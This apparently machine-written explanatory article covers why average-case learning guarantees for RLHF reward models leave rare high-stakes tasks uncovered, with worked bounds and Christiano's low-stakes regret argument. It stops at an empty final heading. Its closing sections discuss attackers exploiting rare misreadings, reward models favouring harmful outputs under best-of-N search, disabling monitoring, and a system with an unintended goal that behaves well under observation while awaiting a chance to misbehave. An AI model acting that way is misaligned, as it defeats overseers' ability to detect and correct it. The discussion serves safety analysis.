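# Average-case guarantees and rare high-stakes tasks in learning human preferences

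## What it means to learn preferences across many tasks

In preference learning, a machine learning system infers what people want from their judgements of its behaviour. People compare some tens of thousands of responses, and the deployed system then acts in millions of situations that nobody has examined. Most of the theorems in statistical learning theory about how well it will do there are average-case guarantees, which bound the error averaged over the situations the system will meet. A system can satisfy such a guarantee and still be wrong on every task of a rare and dangerous kind. AI safety researchers disagree about how much that matters and whether a stronger guarantee is worth the extra effort.

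Here, a task is one situation in which the system must act as people would want, such as a prompt to a chatbot or an assignment to a software agent. A query is one question to a human, usually about which of two responses to a task is better.

### From comparisons to behaviour

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model, a function that scores responses to match those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model, alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. It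 is used mainly for tasks where no program can check the answers.

People give comparisons and the reward model gives scores, so training needs a formula that connects the two. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x, y) is the score of response y on task x, then

P(a person prefers y to y′ on task x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 2 points gives about 88%, and a lead of 5 points gives more than 99%. Training adjusts r until the choices people made are as probable as possible under the formula.

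The formula uses only the differences between scores on the same task. Adding ten points to the score of every response on one task changes no prediction, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the zero level as arbitrary for each prompt. A wide gap between two scores means that people reliably choose one response over the other, which can happen even when the worse one would do little harm. The standard training objective counts each comparison once, whether it is about a birthday poem or a drug dose.

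The reward model matters because it can score responses that no human has seen. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and well-documented case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. Contractors ranked model outputs on about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI fitted a reward model to the rankings, then trained the language model on about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, using only the reward model to score its responses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the advantages of learning the reward separately, since labelled episodes train the reward model and unlabelled ones refine the behaviour.

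The habits learned this way carry over to new tasks, at least in part. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The model could also follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in languages other than English, though both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. It still made simple mistakes, such as treating a false premise in an instruction as true.

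This carry-over is an empirical finding, and the comparisons don't guarantee it. Two reward models can agree on every comparison in the data and disagree completely about a kind of task absent from the data. Both then have the same likelihood, so the model's architecture and the details of training determine which one is learned. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the inference "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data".

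### Task distributions, errors and classes of rules

A guarantee needs a definition of error, which starts from the task distribution D, the probability of each task arising. Among InstructGPT's prompts, for example, around 46% asked for a piece of text, 12% were open questions, and 2% asked the model to extract information from a passage.

The expected error of a rule is the probability that it gives the wrong answer on a random task from D. For a reward model, the natural version is the probability that it puts two responses in the wrong order. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) defines accuracy as the complement of this, the probability of correct ordering when the prompt and the two responses come from a fixed test distribution. Both measures are single numbers that weight each task by how often it occurs.

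The learner picks its rule from a hypothesis class H, a set of candidate rules fixed before the learner sees any data. The class has to be restricted because a rule that memorises every judged comparison and answers "the first response" everywhere else makes no mistakes on the training data, yet may do no better than chance on new comparisons. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) illustrate the same problem with a predictor of tasty papayas. They give the set of all predictors that a C++ program of bounded length can implement as an example of a finite class.

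Many useful classes contain infinitely many rules, so counting the rules can't measure how rich a class is. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures richness as the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose each rule in a class marks the detailed answer as preferred if the question is longer than c words, and the brief answer otherwise, with one rule for every number c. A single question of 20 words can receive either label, since the rule with c = 10 picks the detailed answer and the rule with c = 30 picks the brief one. If we add a second question of 40 words, one labelling is impossible, because no value of c gives the detailed answer for the shorter question and the brief answer for the longer one. Every pair of questions has at least one impossible labelling, so the VC dimension is 1. If the rules instead pick the detailed answer when the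 length is between a and b words, the class can label two questions in all four ways but can never label three in all eight, so the VC dimension is 2.

### The basic bound

The simplest theorem of the PAC type (for "probably approximately correct") concerns a finite class and labels without noise. Let the learner receive m labelled examples, each an independent draw from D, and suppose that some rule in H is right about all of them and about everything else that D produces. If

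m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H that fits all m labels has expected error at most ε.

The symbols promise different things:

- m is the number of labelled examples, here the number of queries that humans answer.
- |H| is the number of candidate rules. It enters through its logarithm, so an enormous class can still be affordable.
- ε limits the error of the learned rule, averaged over D.
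- δ concerns the luck of the draw. A random sample may happen to be unrepresentative, and δ caps the probability of a sample that misleads the learner into an error above ε. When that happens, the theorem places no limit on the error.

The proof starts with a rule whose expected error exceeds ε. The rule matches the correct label on one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and on all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this no higher than δ and solving for m gives the bound. The bound is on average error because the data can eliminate a rule only by containing a task on which the rule fails, and D determines how often such tasks appear.

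Suppose that 1,000 bits are enough to specify any rule in the class, so that |H| = 2^1000 and ln|H| is about 693. The bound then requires about 69,800 examples for an error of 1% with 99% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99.99% takes only about 460 more examples, but halving the permitted error doubles the total.

Noise greatly increases the number of examples needed. Karlin's lecture notes *Algorithms and Uncertainty* (2017) give the standard bound for the case in which no rule fits perfectly: ln(2|H|/δ)/(2ε²) examples are enough to bring every rule's error on the sample within ε of its expected error. With the figures above, that is about 3.5 million examples. The Bradley–Terry model treats human choices as random, so the noise-free formula is a best case for preference data.

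### Two meanings of "distribution-free"

Theorists call these bounds distribution-free because the same m works for every task distribution D. The developer doesn't need to know D or assume anything about its shape.

The theorem says that for every distribution of tasks D, a learner with enough data from D does well on D. It does not say that the learned rule will be accurate on whatever other distribution it later meets. Karlin notes that the freedom in the choice of D is "mitigated" because the training examples and the examples that define the error come from the same distribution. Suppose a company collects comparisons from its chat product and then sells the model as a coding agent. The bound applies to the chat product but not to the coding agent. It would have applied to the coding agent if the comparisons had come from there.

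The stronger reading, which requires accuracy on every distribution of tasks, would be a worst-case guarantee. Some distributions put all their weight on a single task, so accuracy on every distribution would mean accuracy on each task separately. Researchers who train on one distribution and measure accuracy on another have to say how the two relate. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* explicitly distinguishes the two, and the number of comparisons it requires depends on features of the distribution that supplied them.

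### A theorem of this type for preferences

In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask which classes of reward functions a system can learn from human judgements at all. In their setting, an existing model, the reference policy, produces k candidate responses to a task, and the learner must select a good one. Rewards are binary, so each response is either acceptable or not. The learner trains on m random tasks, each with k sampled responses, all correctly labelled.

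The paper proves that a class of reward functions is learnable if and only if its alignment dimension, a relative of the VC dimension, is finite. The alignment dimension is the largest number of triples that the class can shatter, where each triple consists of a task and two responses to it. The class shatters a set of triples if, for every way of choosing one response in each triple as the winner, some reward function in the class accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers.

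The positive result uses a tournament. The learner first trains a comparator to tell an acceptable response from an unacceptable one, then runs it on every pair of candidates and returns the response with the most wins. If the comparator correctly judges every pair that contains one of each, each acceptable response beats all the unacceptable ones, and no unacceptable response can match that score. The reference policy must have at least some probability γ of producing an acceptable response. With at least k = (1/γ) ln(2/ε) candidates, or 11 when γ = 1/2 and ε = 1%, a sample of order (k²/ε)(d + ln(1/δ)) is enough, up to logarithmic factors and an unspecified constant. Without that constant, the formula does not give a labelling budget.

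The paper defines the success probability over a random task from the distribution and the k responses sampled for that task. The separate 1 − δ covers the draw of the training sample and any randomness in the learner. The result is distribution-free in the theorem's sense, because it holds for every task distribution, but it is still an average. The premise about γ is stricter, because it must hold on every task outside a set of probability zero. Even on a very rare kind of task, the reference policy must therefore have a fair chance of producing a good response, though the theorem does not guarantee that the learner will select it.

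The theorem also assumes that the labels are free of error, that the true reward function belongs to the class, and that humans accept or reject responses one by one. Hanneke and colleagues leave learning from true pairwise preferences as an open problem. The theorem also does not guarantee that the common practice of fitting a reward function and then picking the top-scoring response works. The paper constructs learnable classes on which that practice fails for any learned binary reward, and leaves the case of real-valued rewards open.

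### A running example

The calculations from here on use an invented example. A company is about to release an agent that will handle a million tasks. One task in 100,000 is dangerous, such as one where misreading the instruction would lead the agent to delete a hospital's only copy of its records. An ordinary mistake causes 1 unit of harm, and a mistake on a dangerous task causes 1,000,000. Before release, the company collects 50,000 comparisons, one per task, on tasks drawn at random from the distribution the agent will face. That is the same order of magnitude as the 33,000 prompts on which InstructGPT's contractors ranked outputs.

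If the company meets every assumption of the basic bound, including perfect labels, and its rules are the 1,000-bit rules from above, then with 99% confidence its learned rule errs on at most about 1.4% of comparisons. That calculation ignores the costs, and dangerous tasks make up 0.001% of the total, so the bound would hold even if the rule were wrong on all of them.

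## Working out what an average error bound leaves uncovered

Every average-case guarantee allows total failure on some kinds of task, as the company's does on the dangerous ones. Dividing the average error bound by the fraction of tasks that are of a given kind gives the highest error rate the guarantee allows on that kind, and a result of 1 or more means it allows total failure.

### Dividing the error by the probability of the kind

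Let K be a kind of task with probability p under the task distribution D, and let e be the probability that the learned rule errs on a random task from K. Mistakes on K contribute p × e to the expected error. Mistakes on other tasks can only add to that, so if the expected error is at most ε, then p × e is at most ε too. A probability also can't exceed 1, which gives

e ≤ min(1, ε/p).

The guarantee allows no tighter limit than this, because a rule could make all its mistakes on K and none elsewhere. For a bound of 1%, the formula gives these values:

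| Share of all tasks that belong to K | Highest error on K that a 1% bound permits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1% or less | 100% |

A 1% bound therefore doesn't limit the error on any kind of task that makes up 1% of tasks or less. In general, a bound of ε doesn't limit the error on a kind of task whose share p is ε or less.

The same division works for a measured accuracy. Suppose a reward model puts 95% of the response pairs in a test set in the right order, and 2% of the prompts in that set are about medication. The model could be wrong on all the medication prompts, since 5% divided by 2% is more than 1. The p in the formula has to come from the distribution on which the accuracy was measured, here the test set, so it is still 2% even if a hospital later uses the model only for medication questions.

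A smaller δ doesn't help, because a 1% bound that is certainly true still permits every mistake to fall on K.

For the company's dangerous tasks, ε/p is 1.4% divided by 0.001%, or about 1,400. To hold the error on dangerous tasks to 10%, the bound on the expected error would have to be 10% of 0.001%, or one in a million. For a class of 1,000,000 rules and δ = 0.05, ln|H| + ln(1/δ) is about 16.81, so under the basic bound 1,681 labels (16.81/0.01) are enough for an expected error of 1%, and 16.8 million (16.81/0.000001) are enough for one in a million. The company's own class has 2^1000 rules, and the same calculation gives about 700 million labels for an error of one in a million. All these figures assume perfect labels. They are sufficient for the theorem's guarantee, but a learner may do well with fewer.

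### The coverage coefficient

Statisticians often state the problem with two distributions: P, which supplied the data, and Q, on which accuracy matters. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the probabilities that the two give to the same task:

C = the maximum over tasks x of Q(x)/P(x).

A mistake on any task weighs at most C times as much under Q as under P, so the expected error on Q is at most C times the expected error on P. If some task can arise under Q but never under P, then C is infinite and there is no bound.

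The ε/p formula is a special case. Let P be the task distribution and let Q be the same distribution restricted to K. Each task in K becomes 1/p times as likely, and every other task gets probability zero, so C = 1/p. For the company's dangerous tasks, C is 100,000.

A reader who wants to know about dangerous tasks needs a Q that contains only those tasks. If Q is instead next year's traffic, with dangerous tasks up from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 and the rest of the mix unchanged, the coefficient is 100. Multiplying 1.4% by 100 gives 140%, which sets no limit on an error rate. Yet dangerous tasks would still be only 0.1% of the traffic, so the total error would be about 1.5% or less even if every one of them failed. The coefficient therefore exaggerates the effect of the change on the total error, and the total still doesn't show how often dangerous tasks fail.

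Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022) showed in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* that a large coefficient also slows learning when the task is to predict numerical values. They study covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes between training and use but the right answer to each input stays the same. If the largest ratio is B, their bound on the squared error under Q grows with B. In the simplest case, which includes ordinary linear regression, the bound is proportional to B and roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples, so a ratio 100 times larger requires roughly 100 times the data for the same bound. They also prove that, for many standard function classes, no method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor across all problems with that ratio.

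Ma and colleagues also treat a milder condition, which limits the average of the squared ratio under P instead of the ratio's maximum. This helps when the ratio is large on only a few tasks of little importance. It doesn't help when Q contains only the rare kind of task, because the average of the squared ratio is then p × (1/p)² = 1/p, the same as the maximum ratio.

### Coverage of tasks and coverage of responses

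In much of the theory of training on human feedback, "coverage" instead means how well the data or a starting model covers the possible responses to a given prompt. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) divide the probability that a trained model gives a response to a prompt by the probability that the starting model gives it. Their "global coverage" condition puts one limit on this ratio for all models, prompts and responses. They prove that direct preference optimisation, which fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model, needs this condition to guarantee that it reaches the best policy. Reinforcement learning with a reward model needs only a weaker version, restricted to models that stay close to the starting one.

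In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) use the same ratio for the best achievable model. Their coefficient is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the starting model before a good one appears. A coefficient of 1,000 means that good responses are present but hard to find.

Neither coefficient depends on how often a prompt arises. If dangerous prompts became a thousand times rarer, both would stay the same, while the task coefficient 1/p would grow a thousandfold. A dataset can have excellent coverage of responses and still contain no dangerous tasks. Both papers also measure success as an average over prompts, so the division by p applies to their guarantees too.

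*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the largest ratio with a proportion. Its coverage profile is the probability that the trained model makes a response at least N times less likely than the data distribution does, for a random prompt and a random response from that distribution. The profile predicts how well a system does when it draws N responses and keeps the best. Because the profile averages over prompts, it can be 1% even when the model fails completely on a kind of prompt that makes up 1% of the total.

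Poor coverage of responses causes errors. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) describes a case in which a bad response appears only a few times in the data, wins its comparisons by chance, and so gets a high probability in the trained model. More comparisons on the same prompts would reduce that risk, but they would not help with a kind of prompt that the data lacks.

### The chance of missing a rare kind altogether

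If n tasks are independent random draws and each belongs to K with probability p, the chance that none belongs to K is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). For the company, np is 0.5, so its 50,000 samples have about a 61% chance of containing no dangerous task, a 30% chance of containing exactly one, and a 9% chance of containing more than one.

In a simple example from Chen and colleagues, a model has to learn the probability p of a rare outcome from n observations. When n is at most 1/p, there is a substantial chance (about 37% at n = 1/p) that the outcome never appears, and the model that best fits the data then assigns it a probability of zero.

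Drawing at least one task from K with probability 1 − δ requires about ln(1/δ)/p samples. For 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is close to 3, so the company would need about 3/p = 300,000 samples to see at least one dangerous task, six times its budget. For 99% confidence, it would need about 460,000.

One example may also be too few because dangerous tasks can be of several kinds that have little in common. Suppose the company's dangerous tasks divide equally into ten kinds, such as deleting the only copy of a record, paying the wrong supplier and switching off an alarm. Each kind then has a probability of one in a million, and the company needs about 5.3 million samples to be 95% sure of seeing at least one task of each kind.

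### What noisy comparisons add

People sometimes prefer the worse response, so one comparison on a dangerous task may mislead. Suppose that comparisons on such tasks are right 75% of the time, independently of one another, and that the learner takes a majority vote of T of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, puts the chance of a wrong majority at no more than

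exp(−2T × (0.75 − 0.5)²) = exp(−T/8).

This falls to 1% when T is 8 × ln 100, or about 36.8, so 37 comparisons are enough. Ordinary sampling produces one dangerous task per 100,000 draws, so getting 37 takes 3.7 million comparisons on average, 74 times what the company collected.

Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number of comparisons needed. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 19 instead of 37, which lowers the total to 1.9 million. However, a majority vote settles only one question, such as whether the agent should check for backups before deleting anything. If the right answer varies among tasks of the same kind, each variant needs its own votes.

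The calculation of T votes at a cost of 1/p draws each appears in Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper that also gives a limit in the other direction. It considers two possible worlds that differ only in which response is right on K. Comparisons on K lean towards one response in the first world and towards the other response in the second, and comparisons elsewhere carry no information about which world is the real one. After n draws, every learner has an expected shortfall in at least one of the worlds of no less than

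(γ/4) × exp(−npκ).

Here γ is the loss, averaged over all tasks, from choosing the wrong response throughout K, and κ measures how informative one comparison on K is. For comparisons that are right 75% of the time, κ is about 0.55. The calculation requires only that comparisons lean in opposite directions in the two worlds, so the result, which Gaikwad presents as one about biased feedback, also covers honest people who make mistakes.

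The exponent depends on n only through np, the expected number of comparisons on K, because the other comparisons give no information about K in this setting. The human effort required is high because a person must judge every sampled task. Sampling dangerous tasks more often can avoid much of that effort.

### Weighting mistakes by their harm

Error rates also don't measure how much harm each mistake does. In the running example, an agent that always fails on dangerous tasks adds 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10 units of harm per task to the expected loss, while ordinary mistakes at a rate of 1% add 0.01. Over the agent's million tasks, the expected harm is 10 million units from dangerous tasks and 10,000 from ordinary mistakes. Halving the rate of ordinary mistakes would reduce the total expected harm by about 0.05%.

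There is a 61% chance that the company's data contain no dangerous task. Suppose such tasks have two possible answers and nothing else in the data helps determine which is right. Any learner must guess in that case, so under at least one of the two possibilities its expected loss is at least 0.61 × 0.5 × 10, or about 3 units per task. That is 300 times the loss from ordinary mistakes, and perfect labels would not reduce it.

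Many theorems make this hard to see because they assume a bounded loss or reward. Song and colleagues assume that no reward exceeds a fixed size R, and Foster and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and a maximum. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) uses objectives between 0 and 1 and notes that any objective on a finite set of states can be rescaled to that range.

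The rescaling is valid, but it changes the meaning of ε. Dividing every harm in the example by 1,000,000 gives a mistake on a dangerous task a loss of 1 and an ordinary mistake a loss of 0.000001. Constant failure on dangerous tasks then adds only 0.00001 to the expected loss. A bound of 0.01 on the expected rescaled loss looks strict, but in the original units it allows an expected loss of 10,000 per task, which is 1,000 times the loss from constant failure on dangerous tasks. A reader should therefore multiply ε by the largest possible loss in the original units before deciding whether it is small.

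A useful tolerance of 10 units per task requires an ε of 0.00001. The noisy-data formula from Karlin's notes, which extends to any loss between 0 and 1, has ε² in the denominator, so a class of a million rules at 95% confidence would need about 88 billion examples. Much of that number comes from the crude inequality behind the formula. Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for how rarely the large loss occurs, reduces it to a few million, in line with the earlier counts.

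Nayebi concludes that finite samples systematically under-cover rare states with high losses, and that human oversight should concentrate on the parts of the task space that matter for safety. One supporting result is about agents that learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. For any protocol of a certain type, there is a case in which two agents' beliefs differ by ν and the protocol needs on the order of 1/ν samples. This agrees with the 1/p rule. Nayebi also calls reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score through behaviour that people don't want, "globally inevitable". The sampling result doesn't support so strong a claim, because its proof uses a case built to be as hard as possible.

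### Why a better algorithm does not remove the problem

The label counts from the basic bound are sufficient numbers, so a better learning algorithm might in principle need far fewer. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1989), in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, showed how far such savings can go. Let V be the VC dimension of the class, with V at least 2. Any algorithm that guarantees an expected error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every task distribution and every correct rule in the class, needs at least

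(V − 1)/(32ε)

random examples. The theorem covers values of ε up to 1/8 and of δ up to 1/100, and it holds even for an algorithm with unlimited computing power.

The proof builds a distribution over V tasks that the class can label in every possible way. One task is common, with probability 1 − 8ε. The other d = V − 1 are rare, each with probability 8ε/d. Since every labelling of the rare tasks is possible, a learner cannot infer the answer to one from the answer to another.

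Suppose the sample contains at most half of the rare tasks. The learner can only guess on the others, and averaged over all possible labellings it gets half of them wrong, which is at least d/4 mistakes. Each has probability 8ε/d, so the average error is at least 2ε. The error can't exceed 8ε, the total probability of the rare tasks. Since the error averages at least 2ε and is never more than 8ε, for some correct rule it is above ε more than one time in seven.

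The remaining step is to show that a small sample often misses at least half of the rare tasks. A sample of d/(32ε) examples contains only d/4 rare-task examples on average, so the chance that it covers no more than half of the rare tasks is above 7%. One-seventh of 7% is 1%, so the learner fails with probability greater than the allowed δ.

For V = 1,001 and ε = 1%, the common task has a probability of 92%, and each of the 1,000 rare ones has 0.008%. The theorem requires at least 3,125 examples. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) improved the constant by a factor of 8/3, which raises the minimum to about 8,300. Known algorithms come within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound, so it cannot be raised much further.

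Rare tasks are thus already the hard part of meeting an average-case guarantee, but an algorithm can meet it without learning all of them. In this example, a 1% error allows mistakes on 125 of the 1,000 rare tasks, and any of these could be the task that destroys the hospital's records.

### Correct behaviour on tasks outside the data

These calculations show that the agent could fail on dangerous tasks and still meet the guarantee. They don't predict that it will fail. A model may generalise correctly to tasks that weren't in its training data, and for some classes of rules, ordinary data are enough to ensure this.

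The rules discussed earlier rank the detailed answer higher whenever a question is longer than c words. Suppose questions of more than 5,000 words make up one task in 100,000 and the sample contains none. If a person correctly judges that the detailed answer is better for a 200-word question, all the remaining rules have c below 200, so they also agree on every longer question. Dividing by p would still put no limit on the error for the questions of more than 5,000 words.

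A small change to the class removes this benefit. For each rule, add a copy that gives the opposite answer on questions of more than 5,000 words. If the original set of rules was finite, |H| doubles and the basic bound rises by (ln 2)/ε, which is 69 examples at ε = 1%. The average-case guarantee needs almost the same number of examples as before, but judgements on shorter questions, however many there are, can no longer determine the answers to long ones. Whether the data cover a rare kind of task depends on how the class connects it to common tasks, which the size of the class hardly reflects.

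Some statistical theory supports the optimistic case. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) studies estimators trained only on the original distribution and then used on another, where some inputs may be far more common. Under its assumptions, the error on the new distribution shrinks with more data as fast as on the original one, up to a logarithmic factor. It also cites an earlier result that, when a model with a fixed set of parameters can represent the true rule, the standard fit to the original data already has the lowest worst-case error of any method on the new distribution, though that error could still be large.

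*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training agents with learned rewards, likewise argues that the better a model generalises, the less human feedback it needs. It suggests that alignment may be easier for agents that have already learned concepts such as fairness or other people's beliefs, since feedback would then only have to point to those concepts. It also cites adversarial examples as a reason for doubt. These inputs fool a model although people find them easy, which shows that a model can fit its data without generalising as people do.

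Researchers can measure how well reward models do on unseen kinds of task. InstructGPT's partial success in languages that were very rare in its fine-tuning data is encouraging, but following an instruction in French calls for much the same behaviour as following it in English. Dangerous tasks can be harder, because the detail that makes them dangerous may also reverse the right answer. An agent asked to free up disk space should usually delete the old files it finds, but it should stop if one of them is the only copy of a hospital's records. A rule to delete old files gives the same result as a rule to delete them only if a copy exists, as long as there is a copy. If the company's 50,000 comparisons include only tasks where there is one, both rules fit them equally well.

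## Deciding whether good average performance is enough

If the company's agent has learned to delete old files whether or not a copy exists, the damage depends on how much harm one deletion can do and how soon someone corrects the agent. An average-case guarantee is enough when the agent can do only a little harm before its developers retrain it. A reader can check this by multiplying the largest harm one decision can do by the number of decisions the agent makes before a correction takes effect, then comparing the result with the value of the deployment.

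### The low-stakes argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published the reasoning behind this test in 2021. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. A situation is never low-stakes if the system can quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training, because a few of its decisions could matter enormously.

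In a low-stakes setting, developers don't have to foresee the dangerous tasks. They can deploy the system, have people judge the decisions it makes, and retrain it on those judgements. When the mix of tasks changes, the system may do badly for a while before it adapts. For example, a company that trained a model on chat comparisons and then sold it as a coding agent would start collecting comparisons of the agent's outputs. Its early mistakes would do some harm, but by assumption a small number of mistakes can't do much.

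The formal version has three quantities. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, adopt it from Christiano:

- T is the number of decisions in the deployment.
- ρ is the largest difference that any single decision can make to total utility.
- k is the latency. Developers can train on everything up to decision t before the system has to make decision t + k.

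Regret is how much less total utility a system achieves than an aligned system, one that acts as people want. The target is a regret of at most O(ρk√T) over T decisions, where the O hides a constant factor. The average regret per decision is then at most of order ρk/√T, which shrinks as the deployment goes on.

The argument first splits the total regret into losses from single decisions. Let V(t) be the expected total utility if the real system makes the first t decisions and an aligned system makes all the later ones. Then V(0) is the utility with an aligned system throughout, V(T) is the utility with the real one, and

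V(0) − V(T) = [V(0) − V(1)] + [V(1) − V(2)] + … + [V(T − 1) − V(T)].

Each bracket compares two histories that differ in which system made one decision, so it is at most ρ. If a decision causes harm years later, the bracket for that decision includes the harm. An algorithm that keeps the sum of these losses from single decisions small therefore keeps the total regret small. In practice nobody can calculate the losses exactly, because some consequences take years to appear, so Christiano settles for performance that matches an aligned system's in expectation, given what the developers know.

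Online gradient descent is an algorithm that keeps such a sum small. After each decision, it moves the model's parameters a short step in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Suppose that the best fixed parameters lie within a distance R of the starting point and that no loss has a slope steeper than G. With step size η, the regret is at most

R²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

The first term accounts for starting far from the best parameters, and the second for overreacting to single decisions. The step size η = R/(G√T) makes the two terms equal, with a sum of RG√T. The slope G grows in proportion to ρ, so the regret is of order ρ√T when corrections arrive immediately. A delay of k decisions multiplies the regret by at most k.

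This proof assumes that the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. On a convex loss, a short enough step downhill always brings the parameters closer to any setting with a lower loss. Neural networks' losses don't have this property, so a downhill step can move the parameters away from a better setting and into a local minimum, where no short step lowers the loss. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the models that developers train in practice.

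Christiano argues that a similar bound is still reasonable to expect for neural networks. If gradient descent can't find the best parameters, that hurts both aligned and unaligned models, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Any alignment method also needs an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and that explanation would provide most of what is needed to justify the bound. The experiments he knew of in 2021 were broadly consistent with this.

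Comparing the agent with the best findable model has a weakness, though, because the company's real alternative may be a human clerk. If no model that training can find can identify the only copy of a hospital's records, the regret can be zero even when the agent deletes records that a clerk would have kept.

### Putting numbers into the bound

Suppose an agent makes a million decisions, each worth 1 unit when it is right, so that the deployment is worth a million units in total. Ignoring the constant factor, the bound gives these losses:

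| Largest harm ρ | Latency k | ρk√T | Share of the total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 10 | 1 million | 100% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 million | 100 times the total |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 million | 10 times the total |

Most developers would accept a loss of 1%, so an average-case guarantee is enough for them in the first case. With ρ = 10,000, the bound allows a loss far larger than the total value the deployment could produce. Retraining after every decision doesn't fix this, as the last row shows. Running for longer would eventually help, but with k = 10 the allowed loss falls to 1% of the value only after 100 trillion decisions.

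More generally, if a good decision is worth 1 unit, the loss over T decisions is at most a share s of the total value when ρk is at most s√T. For example, to keep the loss within 1% over a million decisions, ρk can be at most 10.

A deployment that exceeds this limit isn't necessarily harmful, because the formula treats every decision as if it could do the largest possible harm. In the company's case, ρ is 1,000,000 and only about ten of the million tasks are dangerous. With k = 10, the bound is 10 billion units, but an agent that got every task wrong would do only about 11 million units of harm.

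Counting the dangerous tasks directly is more informative. If they all have the same right answer, and the agent can learn it from one failure, retraining cuts the number of failures from about ten to one. That failure still does a million units of harm, which equals the value of the whole deployment. If the tasks instead divide into the ten equally likely kinds described earlier, and the agent has to learn each kind separately, about 6.3 kinds will appear on average among a million tasks. The agent fails once on each, so retraining reduces the harm only from 10 million units to about 6.3 million.

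### Why a deployment may not be low-stakes

Retraining corrects the agent but doesn't restore the records. The bound also adds gains and losses together, so a million good decisions for other customers could offset one hospital's loss in the total. This kind of harm can be hard to notice in routine work. One wrong character can stop a program from running even if the rest is correct, and ρ for that character is then the value of the whole program. Disabling the monitoring or the retraining is even worse, because k then has no upper limit.

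Attackers can make rare tasks common. If someone discovers that the agent misreads a certain deletion request and sends it a thousand times, it no longer matters that ordinary users sent it once in 100,000 tasks. A PAC bound gives no protection, because it limits error only on the distribution that supplied the training data. The regret bound for convex losses is stronger because its proof does not require tasks to arrive at random. It holds even if an adversary chooses every task, as long as some single rule in the class handles all of them well. Attackers are a serious objection to the low-stakes argument only where a single successful attack does serious damage. An attack that makes a chatbot rude, for example, works until the next retraining and does little damage in the meantime.

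Optimisation can have the same effect without any attacker. Suppose that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a harmful response to a prompt, and that the reward model mistakenly gives harmful responses the highest score. A system that generates one response returns a harmful one 0.01% of the time, but a system that generates 10,000 and returns the highest-scoring one does so about 63% of the time. Agents can also change which tasks arise, since their actions lead them into situations that no user would have set up. If the first few bad results are tolerable, developers can respond by collecting judgements on whatever the optimised system produces, so that the training data reflect its current behaviour.

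Running many copies of a model raises k. If a thousand copies each make one decision a minute and retraining takes a day, they make 1.44 million decisions before any correction, more than in the whole deployment in the example. The copies also share their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. This weakens the common safeguard of letting several copies vote. If three voters are each wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time when their errors are independent, but 1% of the time when they all make the same errors.

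The most disputed concern is a system that behaves well until it meets a rare opportunity to do something its developers would never allow. Such a system might have acquired a goal they didn't intend and might avoid misbehaving wherever they would notice and correct it. Retraining would then have no mistakes to correct. The regret bound doesn't exclude this behaviour. With ρ = 1 and k = 10, it permits a total loss of 10,000 units. If each error loses 1 unit, a system could make 990,000 perfect decisions, get the last 10,000 wrong, and still satisfy the bound, with a loss of 1% of the deployment's value. If one decision can lose 10,000 units, a single error can do as much harm.

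Researchers disagree about how likely it is that a system would perform well while waiting for an opportunity to misbehave, and Buhl and colleagues take no position. A developer doesn't need to settle the question in a low-stakes setting, because no single opportunity would gain the system much. In a high-stakes setting, a good average record is weak evidence of safety, because a system waiting for an opportunity would have the same record.

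### Lowering the stakes

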